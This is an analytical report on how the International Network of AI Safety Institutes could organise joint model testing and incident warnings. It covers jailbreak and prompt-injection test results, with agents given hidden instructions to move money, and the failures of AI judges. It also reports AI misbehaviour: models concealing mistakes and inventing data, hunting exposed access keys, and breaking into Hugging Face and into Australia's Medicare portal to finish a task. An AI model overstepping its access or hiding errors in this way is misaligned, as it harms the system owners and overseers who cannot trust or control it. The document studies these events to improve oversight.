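Resilience networks fail when too much depends on a few members. In 2012 a power failure in India spread through a highly centralised grid and left 670 million people without electricity. Resilience networks also fail when their members are too alike. Slaughter cites the organisational theorist Sean Safford, who compared two American manufacturing towns hit by the same economic crisis. Both towns had plenty of ties, but in Youngstown, Ohio, the business and civic networks were largely the same circle of people, so the decline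 of steel damaged both networks. In Allentown, Pennsylvania, the two networks overlapped less, and civic leaders could still bring people together after the business leadership had collapsed.

### Task networks

The subtypes of task network differ in how much is settled at the start. In a *cooperation* network, members carry out a prescribed task in a prescribed way. In a *collaboration* network, members have a task, which may change, and must work out the method together. In an *innovation* network, members have only a general goal and look for new ideas.

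Slaughter recommends the core-periphery pattern for cooperation between parties that distrust each other. People in the core deal with each other repeatedly and keep cooperating even when others around them refuse. One of her examples is the nuclear negotiation with Iran, in which small teams met over several years while hard-liners at home objected. When Iran later captured a US Navy patrol boat, US Secretary of State John Kerry phoned Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, and the sailors were free in less than a day.

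Her main example of collaboration is military. In 2004 General Stanley McChrystal led the American special operations forces fighting al-Qaeda in Iraq, a network that adapted faster than his hierarchy could. He first organised his people into small teams. They trusted their own teammates but looked down on the other teams, so he then linked the teams. He wanted each person to know someone on every team, which did not require everybody to know everybody. With 20 teams of ten, for instance, connecting all 200 people to each other would take 19,900 ties. Connecting everyone within each team, and each person to one contact on every other team, would take only 2,800. McChrystal also opened up the daily briefing so that the teams had enough information to act on their own judgement. Almost 7,000 people joined it for more than two hours each day.

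An innovation network usually has one organisation at the centre that collects ideas from many groups outside it. Companies such as Procter & Gamble do this when they post research problems on a public platform. The pattern of ties between members can also affect what kind of work they do. Slaughter cites research on open-source software in which centralised groups of developers fixed more bugs and decentralised groups added more features.

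Too many connections can paralyse a task network, and with too few, its members miss vital information. She offers no formula for the right number. Free-riding is another danger, which she explains using a distinction from economics. Contributions are *strategic complements* if members are more willing to contribute when their neighbours do, and *strategic substitutes* if they are less willing because their neighbours' efforts are enough. When contributions are substitutes, a new tie between two contributors can reduce the total effort, because one of them may stop contributing.

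This could easily happen among AI safety institutes. If one shares its test of a model, another has less reason to run its own, which saves money but removes an independent check. But it is not inevitable. In climate policy, where one might also expect substitutes, Slaughter reports an analysis of 14,000 cases of participation in international initiatives, which found that cities, companies and other groups were more likely to join where national policy was already strong.

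### Scale networks

*Replication* networks spread by copying a template. Bill Wilson, the founder of Alcoholics Anonymous, wrote a twelve-step programme and let anyone start a chapter without asking permission. TEDx, a programme of local conferences modelled on TED talks, is a little stricter. Organisers need a licence and have to follow a detailed format, but they choose their own speakers. They held about 10,000 events in the programme's first years.

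*Coordination* networks suit problems that many organisations are already working on separately. Slaughter says they have to be star-shaped, with a centre that has enough staff and money to coordinate the others but cannot give them orders. Her best example is GAVI, the global vaccine alliance founded in 2000. It brings together governments, drug companies, charities, researchers and the World Health Organization, and by the time she wrote it had immunised more than 500 million children. It had to be large because no single poor country could offer a big enough market to justify developing a vaccine.

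*Cumulation* networks divide a large job into small pieces and combine the results, as Wikipedia does with articles. They have a central platform and only weak ties among contributors, whose judgements would be less independent if they all knew each other well. Somebody at the centre has to control quality.

Scale networks fail in different ways. A coordination network without a properly funded centre is little more than a list of organisations. A cumulation network can collect unreliable material. Early in the Syrian civil war, opposition activists circulated photographs of atrocities, but some were fake, and government supporters added their own pictures to add to the confusion. A replication network spreads harmful templates just as well as useful ones. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton about the book, Slaughter described how Islamist groups had put instructions for murder online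 to inspire attackers they had never met.

### A network with two purposes

Team Rubicon is hard to classify in this scheme. Two former US marines founded it to help after the Haiti earthquake, and it had 38,000 volunteers, mostly military veterans, when Slaughter wrote about it. Its teams deploy to disasters within 24 hours, which makes it a response network. But Slaughter discusses it in her chapter on scale because it grows by replication. Veterans in Britain, Norway and the Philippines run their own branches, with only seed money, guidance and shared norms from the American organisation.

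Team Rubicon can both respond to disasters and add new branches because it uses close ties for deployments and loose ties for branches. A team in a disaster zone has to pass on information quickly and may have to fit into a government's chain of command, while a new branch needs a good template and the freedom to adapt it. It therefore makes more sense to classify an organisation's activities than the organisation as a whole. The same ten AI safety institutes could use one pattern of ties for warnings and another for joint tests.

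### How well does the classification hold up?

Slaughter admits that her categories overlap and calls them a starting point for people who have to build networks. The overlap is considerable. Within a few pages, she uses Wikipedia as an example of cumulation, collaboration and coordination. She also describes McChrystal's briefing as a complete network in one passage and as a star in another, although with ten members a complete network has 45 ties and a star has nine.

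The classification is more useful for identifying a network's purpose than for deciding how to arrange it. The star pattern appears under innovation, coordination and cumulation, so nobody can work out how to arrange a network just from knowing that it is meant for scale. The nine subtypes are a better guide to arrangement than the three forms. The evidence is also uneven, because most of the cases are successes described after the event, and few compare similar networks built in different ways, as Safford did with Allentown and Youngstown. Slaughter herself says that nobody yet knows how to test or improve such designs.

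Reviewers were more concerned about whether governments would build these networks at all. Hafner-Burton (2018), reviewing *The Chessboard and the Web*, admired the book but thought it unlikely that many states would flatten hierarchies they had carefully built and guarded. She added that trust takes a lot of time and effort, and that too many voices can produce a cacophony. Agranoff (2017), in *Networks and Governments*, read the book as less radical and praised Slaughter for recognising that networks grow out of governments and work alongside them.

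Slaughter told Knowledge at Wharton that regular meetings take little effort compared with rebuilding relationships after they have broken down. That is plausible for a star or a small core, but less so as the number of ties grows. Hafner-Burton's point about effort probably matters more for AI safety institutes than her point about hierarchies, because several of them are small and most have no regulatory powers to give up.

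The New Republic's *Anne-Marie Slaughter Tries to Make Sense of the New Global Order* raised the further problem that members of even a carefully designed network may leave the work to others. The book partly answers this with research by Elinor Ostrom, a Nobel laureate who studied shared resources. She found that irrigation systems run by farmers performed better than those run by governments, because the farmers could talk to each other, settle disputes and prevent overuse. However, farmers can see who is taking too much water, while an AI safety institute cannot easily tell what another has found and kept to itself.

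### What to expect of the AI safety institutes

No author seems to have applied the three forms to AI safety institutes, so the expectations below are inferences from Slaughter's account. Some proposals for the Network resemble her patterns. Araujo and colleagues suggested core members who see most of the information and accept limits on their reach, and outer members who see less but have more freedom. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* outlined a permanent component, probably Britain and the United States, with one to three rotating members and input from affiliates and observers. With one rotating member, the core would have three members. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* recommends a distributed "network of networks" over a centralised system for governing AI in general.

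A resilience network of institutes should have a broad and varied membership, since nobody knows where a dangerous model or incident will first be discovered. Sensitive details may still have to stay within smaller groups. The network's mandate can be narrow, but members have to agree beforehand on who may send a warning, what it may contain and who receives it. Slaughter told Knowledge at Wharton that nobody can simply build a network in the middle of a crisis. If institutes with no prior arrangement warned each other quickly and fully, that would be evidence against the need to agree beforehand. To last, the network also needs at least two ways to reach every member and regular use between crises.

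A task network should be smaller and include only the institutes that can contribute to the job, and its members can change from one job to the next. Its mandate has to be more specific than one for warnings, with an agreed product, a deadline and a way to settle disagreements about method. Durability matters least here, because a group that dissolves after finishing its work has succeeded if it leaves usable records. Such a group would probably struggle if all ten members had to take part in everything, or if some could leave the testing to others.

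A scale network should be as open to new members as possible, because its purpose is to reach countries that do not yet have the methods. Someone needs a mandate to maintain the template and check the quality of the copies. Whether the work would continue without the centre depends on the subtype. Institutes that have learned to run a method alone could carry on if the centre closed, as chapters of Alcoholics Anonymous could. If institutes only send results to a central platform or rely on a central office to organise them, the work would probably stop when the centre lost its staff or budget.

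## How well does joint testing work as a task network?

Joint testing exercises are the closest thing the Network has to a task network. The Network has published three so far. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looked for a later exercise and found none.

| | Pilot | Multilingual exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
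| Leads | United States, UK, Singapore | Singapore and Japan (languages), UK (cybersecurity) | Singapore (leakage and fraud), UK (cybersecurity) |
| Other members | Gave input | All the others | All the others except the United States |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Four main models, all anonymous |
| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, in the leakage and fraud tests |
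| Size | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language, plus cybersecurity tests | 156 tasks per language, plus 119 cybersecurity tasks |
| Scoring | Comparison with known answers | An AI judge, then people | Two AI judges and people; success rates in cybersecurity |

### The pilot

In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. They used three public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions: grade-school maths problems, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, and a test in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that the first two were probably so easy that they couldn't separate good models from very good ones. That didn't matter much, because the aim was to find out what happens when several governments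 run the same test.

The three institutes got different scores on the maths test, although it should have been simple to reproduce. The Americans scored 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples and had it reason in writing before it answered, and the American and Singaporean teams had even used the same examples. Their experts met every week, and the teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two technical choices: how much text the model could write while reasoning, and how the software picked the final answer out of that text. Either choice can lower a model's score even when its maths is correct. Once the teams had aligned their code, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

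The institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the reading test. The American team spent extra time refining detailed instructions and had the model reason in writing, while the other two gave it basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in Britain's, on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines two kinds of accuracy. Debugging could not resolve this difference because it did not come from a mistake. The higher score is a better guide to what the model can do for a determined user, and the lower ones may be closer to what a casual user would see. The institutes decided that a range of results described the model better than one number.

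Only the American institute ran the third test. The model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili, but the worked examples were all in English, which may have widened the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers, and the next exercise was largely an attempt to provide them.

### The multilingual exercise, step by step

The members agreed to study whether a model's safeguards hold in different languages, whether its refusals are helpful, and whether an AI model can reliably score the answers. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account of this strand.

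The full set had 699 prompts from three existing collections. Of these, 251 were jailbreaks, which try to trick a model into ignoring its rules, 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some languages received only part of the set. The Canadian team translated 148 prompts into Cantonese, none of them jailbreaks. Safeguards turned out to be weakest against jailbreaks, so a good result in Cantonese is less reassuring than the same result in French.

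Members produced more than 6,000 new translated prompts, often by correcting machine translations. Translators followed guidelines to leave personal names unchanged, which kept the versions consistent but put English names into Farsi and Telugu sentences. Differences in national law also caused problems. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team was judging answers for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where the copyright had expired in 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

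Singapore tuned the settings and ran the tests in all ten languages on Moonshot, its own testing platform. It repeated the test three times in English and twice in Japanese, found the results consistent enough, and relied on a single run for each language. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. In Japan's run, jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The rates for the other model were 33% and 23%.

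The models often didn't answer in the language of the question. One replied in English to more than 75% of the Telugu prompts. Some Telugu answers counted as safe only because they were unrelated to the question, and the annotator doubted that such answers were as harmless as the label implied.

*Scoring the answers.* Another AI model first judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant. Speakers of the language then made the final judgement. The two disagreed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The most common reason was that the answer opened with a warning but then gave harmful help, and the AI judge often considered only the warning. Outside English, jailbreak prompts caused the most disagreement, partly because the judge failed to recognise malicious intent. It also missed plainer failures. In one French test, it recorded that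 a model had kept a password secret, although the model had replied that it could not reveal the password but could confirm that it was not "Delta012", which was the password.

In one set of Japan's results, covering 400 answers from each of two models, people found 81 unacceptable answers from the first model and 30 from the second. The AI judge caught 41 of the 81 and 11 of the 30. It raised no false alarms, so its warnings were useful, but a tester who relied on it alone would have missed more than half of the unacceptable answers across the two models.

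Wording that should have been irrelevant could also change the AI judge's verdict. The Canadian team found an example in the answers to a prompt for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The hero had a Western name in the English answer and an Afghan name in the Farsi answer. The judge rejected only the Farsi answer, on the grounds that it endorsed illegal weapons.

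On average, people accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly slightly worse than the English results, but stayed within about 10–15% of them. Human scorers also differed in their judgements. For example, when a French annotator and an English one read similar answers about disabling copyright protection, only the French annotator thought the answers were detailed enough to act on. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. The general pattern is therefore probably sound, but small gaps between two languages could come from the prompts, the translation or the annotator.

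The same exercise had a cybersecurity strand, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). The UK tested Mistral Large on 40 hacking tasks and a French government benchmark of 13,000 prompts, with ten attempts at each. This time the members agreed the settings beforehand and used one British testing tool, Inspect, so they avoided much of the reconciling they had to do after the pilot.

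### Testing agents

The third exercise was harder because it tested agents, which are AI systems that plan a course of action and use tools such as email or a web browser. Testers have to follow everything the agent did as well as read its final answer. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes both strands of the exercise.

Singapore's strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless requests that involved a file or website containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third group were innocent requests that were easy to carry out unsafely, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. The tools were simulated, so no real money or data could move.

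One model acted safely in about 46% of tasks on average across the nine languages, and the other in about 23%. An agent also failed a task if it refused a harmless request or couldn't operate the tools, so not every failure was unsafe. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The French team concluded that a single pass rate for such different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret, which seems right.

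Canada's work on Farsi shows how a model can look safe because it is less capable. The weaker model did 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English at not leaking sensitive information. The Canadian team thinks the model was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi. If so, it may become less safe as its Farsi improves, and a government that read only the pass rate would draw the wrong conclusion.

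The samples were also small. With 156 tasks per language, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, not counting possible errors in translation or scoring. The two AI judges disagreed with people on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The British strand used two sets of hacking puzzles, in which an agent has to find hidden text. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran the same baseline tests on two open models, then each varied different settings. With the standard prompt, the models succeeded in 67.5% and 56.5% of attempts on the easier set, and in 10.5% and 8.2% on the harder one.

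The stronger model used up its allowance of text in about 81% of its failures on the harder set. When the institutes doubled the allowance from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), it solved almost no additional tasks, because it was mostly repeating itself. Problems with the test itself may have caused many other failures. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", and four out of ten attempts failed as a result.

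The report contains some slips. Its detailed results show that the stronger model, Model E, got worse when the testers raised the temperature, which makes output more random. The summary of key findings and the British institute's web page both wrongly attribute this to Model F. The Canadian and French chapters also give different English pass rates for the same model, 57.1% and 60%, perhaps because they treated unscorable tasks differently. Neither slip changes the main conclusions, but a report by nine members needs an editor with time to check it.

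### Did the institutes learn from one exercise to the next?

The institutes learned quite a lot from one exercise to the next. After the pilot, they agreed on more settings in advance. In the multilingual exercise, annotators could see the AI judge's verdicts, and Japan suggested hiding them to avoid bias. In the agent exercise, the institutes kept the verdicts off the main scoring sheet, used two AI judges instead of one, and recorded whether an answer was coherent as well as whether it was safe.

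Members did not fully apply other lessons. Vij and colleagues recommended running tests several times in every language, but Singapore's strand of the agent exercise again relied on one run for each language and model. They also recommended adapting prompts to local culture, which members did only in places. For example, the Hindi version of Kenya's fraud tasks replaced M-Pesa, a Kenyan mobile payment service, with Airtel Money. Repeated runs and careful adaptation both take staff time, which is scarce at small institutes, and a fixed deadline leaves little room for either.

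### When two governments tested unreleased models

The American and British institutes also worked as a pair, testing two models in 2024 before the companies released them. They described their tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, and their tests of OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

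For the US and UK institutes, "joint" testing meant something different. They ran "separate but complementary tests" on Claude, covering biology, cybersecurity, software and safety, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024). This makes good use of limited time with an unreleased model, because each institute can do what it is best at. But separate tests give less opportunity to catch the kind of error that the maths test revealed.

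Since then, pre-release testing has come to look more like a set of national arrangements. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced American models, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026). The British institute has its own access to models, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the British institute and the American centre still do together, partly because the American centre has stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

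The United States took no part in the agent exercise, but it may not have withdrawn from joint testing for good. According to the Australian Government, it attended the July 2025 meeting where the Network published the results. The exercise also used an American version of the harder hacking puzzles. In December 2025, the American centre hosted Network members in San Diego to discuss automated evaluations (CAISI, 2026).

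### What does a small group gain, and what does it lose?

Fewer people have to agree in a small group. Three institutes form three pairs, while nine form 36. In the pilot, three teams could read each other's transcripts line by line and find the bug within about two months. According to Korea AISI, the agent exercise was due to run from April to July 2025. That exercise involved far more work, so the comparison is only weak evidence that small groups are faster.

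The argument about trust is stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI let two governments test models before releasing them to the public. The Network's exercises mostly used models that anyone could download, so no company had to trust nine or ten governments with a secret. The EU AI Office's new power to impose fines makes such trust harder. For sensitive work, a group of two or three governments is probably the only realistic option.

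Small groups cover fewer languages and risks. None of the three institutes that led the pilot could supply native speakers of all fourteen languages, and Kenya's ten fraud tasks covered risks that a group without Kenya could easily have missed. The language gap remains. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a small test of another Llama model, which gave no unsafe answers to 75 harmful prompts in English and between five and eight in each of five other languages. The test relied on machine translation and an AI judge, both of which caused problems in the Network's exercises, so the exact numbers may be off. But it suggests that a group testing only in English could find no problems in a model that gives unsafe answers in other languages.

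A larger group doesn't necessarily share the work fairly. Adan and colleagues coded every member's role in all three exercises and found that the leads always ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. There is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya went from annotating answers in the second exercise to writing its own tasks in the third, but Singapore ran those tasks and scored them with Singapore's instruments. The records do not show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. That would spread skills, but nine strands with nine leads would be slow. It seems more practical to rotate the lead between exercises and let a newer institute run part of the test alongside an experienced one.

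### How well does joint testing fit the form?

The exercises have most of the features of a task network. Each had a defined product, a published report, and named leads, although accounts differ slightly on who led the agent exercise. The Australian Government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) lists Japan as a third lead. Each exercise was also due in time for an international meeting, which gave the members a deadline they wanted to meet.

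Members mostly contributed what they were good at, and their expertise did not simply follow national borders. Canada had staff who spoke Cantonese, Farsi and Telugu, and Singapore covered Hindi, although India is not a member. In Slaughter's terms, the exercises were collaboration networks, because members had to work out the method as they went along.

Joint testing was weaker at settling disagreements about method. In the multilingual exercise, Singapore wrote the scoring guide after discussion with the others. The guide required the Canadian annotator to accept an answer that explained how to make fake news videos of a public figure, because the answer came with a warning. The annotator followed the rule and recorded an objection. That kept the scores consistent, but the exercise had no procedure for deciding whether the rule was right.

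The larger exercises also lost some of the duplication that had made the pilot useful. If Singapore had run the maths test alone, nobody would have known that its score of 89.9% was more than six points too low. When Singapore later ran tests in ten languages, other members independently repeated only two. Slaughter describes this as the danger of substitutes, in which one member's effort makes another's seem unnecessary. The British strand of the agent exercise did better because three members ran the same baseline before dividing the remaining work.

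This suggests that in future groups, two or three institutes should run the same core test separately, and others should join if they bring a language, a type of risk or a technical skill that the group lacks. The group should agree its settings and scoring rules in writing before it starts, name someone to settle disputes, and disband once it has published. The whole Network does not need to take part in every exercise, but it should receive the results.

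The exercises so far have a mixed record of leaving material that others can use. Singapore published the multilingual prompts in a public repository, so any institute can run them again. The agent report describes its tasks in detail but does not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the test and check the scores. The members had not published a fourth exercise by November 2026, which is not a failure in itself, and they have meanwhile turned to written guidance. But AI agents have improved a great deal since July 2025, and Seah and colleagues warned that their advice on how much text to allow might not hold for more capable models.

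### Does it matter if joint tests decide nothing?

None of these exercises determined whether a company could release a model, and the Network never meant them to. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes said in 2025 that nobody should take the results as a sign that a model was unsafe or fit for release. The models in the pilot and the multilingual exercise were already public, and the agent report kept its scores anonymous, so it put no pressure on any particular developer. A critic could fairly say that the institutes have spent scarce staff time exchanging information while companies kept making the important decisions. Even the American and British tests of Claude did not inform the public before its release, because the institutes published their results four weeks afterwards.

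Decisions based on test results need reliable measurements. Suppose a law required extra safeguards for any model that scored above 92% on a test of a dangerous skill, and that Singapore's maths scores had come from that test. The law would have required the safeguards at 96.2% but not at 89.9%, even though the model was the same. A company that disliked the second result could have cited the first. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) adds that, although leading companies have now committed to giving outside evaluators access, someone still has to make sure that the results are useful.

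This reply justifies the exercises only if somebody eventually uses the methods to make decisions, and none of the three reports connects its findings to a decision about a particular model. That is most likely to happen in the EU, where the AI Office can now restrict a model's sale. The office was one of the three members that ran the hacking tests in 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). If a company challenged a decision to restrict its model, the office would have to defend its settings, scoring and test environment, and even a misnamed file could matter a great deal.

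## Can the institutes warn one another as a resilience network?

The Network has no agreed way for its members to warn one another when something goes wrong, and its mission statement does not cover incidents. Unlike joint tests, which members can schedule, warnings have to be sent whenever a problem arises.

### What a warning system needs

The members would have to agree on what counts as an incident. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, lists open questions such as how much damage an event must do and what it means for an AI system to "cause" it. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six cases of misbehaviour by its models (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models in training tried to conceal mistakes and invent missing data. In another, a model searched public code for exposed access keys. A definition that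 required financial or physical damage might exclude both cases, while one that covered any unauthorised behaviour would include both but could produce more reports than ten small offices can handle.

Severity levels help institutes handle a flood of warnings, because only the higher levels need an urgent response. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear events, which lets countries interpret a report without first arguing about its terms. AI incidents are harder to grade. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but then fails to improve itself, which leaves everyone unsure how dangerous the situation is. Harm can build up if institutes raise too few alarms, but people stop listening after too many false ones. Mengesha also cites experiments on climate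 cooperation in which people stopped contributing when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay. So it is probably better to tie the levels to events that an institute can observe ("the agent ran commands on someone else's server") than to estimates of how dangerous a model is.

Each institute also needs a secure contact point, and each message needs a rule about who else may see it. Suppose the British institute warns Singapore's institute that AI agents are exploiting a flaw in hospital software. Without a rule on whether Singapore's institute may tell its hospitals, a careful official there will either ask the British institute and wait for an answer, or say nothing.

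The network would also need someone to answer warnings at night. Staffing one post around the clock takes 4.2 full-time people (168 hours a week ÷ 40), before allowing for holidays and illness. That is almost a fifth of the roughly 23 staff at Japan's institute. If the institutes shared the watch, each would need far fewer people. Tokyo could cover midnight to 08:00 GMT (09:00 to 17:00 local time), London 08:00 to 16:00 GMT, and Washington or Ottawa the rest, which is 11:00 to 19:00 local time in winter. Weekends would still need people on call.

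A warning network works only if its members have promised in advance to use it. Mengesha finds that nuclear safety, public health and infrastructure protection all have a prior commitment to notify, compatible procedures and a permanent place to meet. Under the International Health Regulations, for example, a government that judges an outbreak to be a possible international emergency must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. For AI, Mengesha proposes a registry in which companies, cloud providers and governments file "if-then" plans stating what would make them act and what they would do. The institutes could try this among themselves with fairly little effort by telling one another which events they would report and to whom.

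A warning is also only useful to a government that can act on it. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, suggest taking a scenario, such as an unreleased model that escapes to rented computers, and asking who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for the response and what legal powers that agency would need. In a pilot, they rated government capabilities against four kinds of scenario. Joint international action ranked near the top under almost every rule they used to set priorities. They judged that governments could partly handle biological and cyber crises with existing institutions, but were much less ready for a loss of control over an AI system. The ranking is little more than an informed guess, because the ratings cover only 13 of 65 capabilities and at most two people rated each one.

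### What could the British and American institutes share?

Thurnherr's paper focuses on the two institutes that have the most information to share because they have the closest contact with leading companies. It considers whether sharing each kind of information would build capacity, trust or consensus, whether the information is sensitive or belongs to a company, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. The institutes should share by default if both risks are absent, and decide case by case if either is unclear. If either is clearly present, they should withhold the information from the Network for now, though they might still share it with a trusted ally.

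| Information | Share with the Network? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| Lessons from building an institute, research plans | By default | Helps newer institutes and avoids duplicated work |
| Evaluation standards | By default | Helps members develop and interpret tests |
| Risk management standards | By default | Builds agreement on how to estimate a risk |
| Evaluation software, such as Inspect | By default | Lets others contribute sooner |
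| Definitions of an AI incident | By default | Would make a later reporting system easier to set up |
| Preliminary safety and evaluation research | Case by case | May contain ways to make models more capable |
| Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Case by case | Could show criminals which models are worth stealing |
| Detailed evaluation methods | Case by case | Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities also help misuse |
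| Results of pre-release tests, after release | Case by case | Too much detail could damage relations with the developer |
| Results of tests on released models | Case by case | The same |
| Reports of cyber incidents at AI companies | Not by default | Could reveal weaknesses and help thieves take a model |
| Results of pre-release tests, before release | Not by default | Could leak to competitors or rival states |
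| Access to unreleased models | Not by default | The same |
| Model weights, private data, trade secrets | Not by default | The same |

Losing companies' trust may be the most immediate of these risks. An institute without legal powers could lose access to the next model after a single careless disclosure. Thurnherr also mentions that preparing material for others takes staff time, and that institutes that share everything may all end up relying on the same flawed method.

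The most useful warnings for a resilience network are at the bottom of the table. A finding that a model can break out of its test environment is most useful before the model's release, which is when the scheme would withhold it. This suggests sharing information in two circles. All ten members would share definitions, standards and general alerts, while two or three that trust one another would share specific findings. Thurnherr acknowledges that the scheme also depends on conditions that can change, including whether institutes can compel companies to provide information, as the EU AI Office now can.

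Cyber incidents need finer distinctions than the table allows. A report on how thieves entered an AI company's network reveals the company's weaknesses, while a message telling a government that an agent has entered one of its servers mainly reveals the government's. In 2026 Australia waited a long time for a message of the second kind. Withholding such a message from the affected country protects at most the company's reputation.

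### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of its usual safeguards. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and discovered a way into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, run by the agency Services Australia, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI found no sign that the model had reached any patient's records, according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI's later review found activity on the websites of three more Australian bodies, some of it apparently limited to public data.

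Emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November made it possible to reconstruct the delay. The table's entries up to 19 September come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Dates are in Australian time. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the breach to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
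|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal between about 4 and 5 a.m. | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email during a daily check, almost 36 hours later | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber security agency | 88 |
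| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute have heard by about this date | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese announces the breach | 97 |

*From the breach to its discovery.* For the first 54 days, nobody seems to have known about the breach. OpenAI found it only because it reviewed its old training and evaluation runs after a more serious incident in July, when its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A network of institutes could have sent its members a general alert in July, advising governments to check whether agents had been inside their systems. But Services Australia would have needed to know what to look for in its records, such as the addresses the agent had used, and only OpenAI could have supplied that. An alert might have brought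 the discovery forward by some weeks, or it might have led to a lot of fruitless searching.

OpenAI knew of the breach for at least 29 days before it told Australia by email. The company wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a full account, but later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, earlier in September, and Marles said Altman had not mentioned the breach.

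The Network could have saved the most time here. OpenAI already knew the American and British institutes from pre-release testing. If it had told either of them on 12 August, and that institute had called its Australian counterpart the same day, Australia would have known a month earlier. But OpenAI had no duty to tell either institute, and neither had a duty to pass the news on.

Australia was largely responsible for the last nine days of delay, between the email's arrival and the news reaching the people in charge. The email arrived at 2:42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and a weekend passed before they began to verify it. Services Australia told the national cyber security agency on day five, and the AI Safety Institute heard only around day nine. A listed contact at the institute, with someone on duty, could have saved most of this time, though staff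 would still have had to confirm the flaw and OpenAI would have had to know that the contact existed.

At best, a working network would have cut 38 days (29 + 9) from the 92 that passed before the Australian institute heard. If OpenAI had waited just as long but written to a better address, that would have saved at most nine days.

The first email also shows why a warning needs follow-up. OpenAI wrote in it that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the time it apologised on 28 September, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it was reporting that the model had retrieved some. Early warnings will often contain errors, which are acceptable for the sake of speed if the sender corrects them quickly and the recipient doesn't treat the warning as the final account. Services Australia took twelve days to ask OpenAI for more information.

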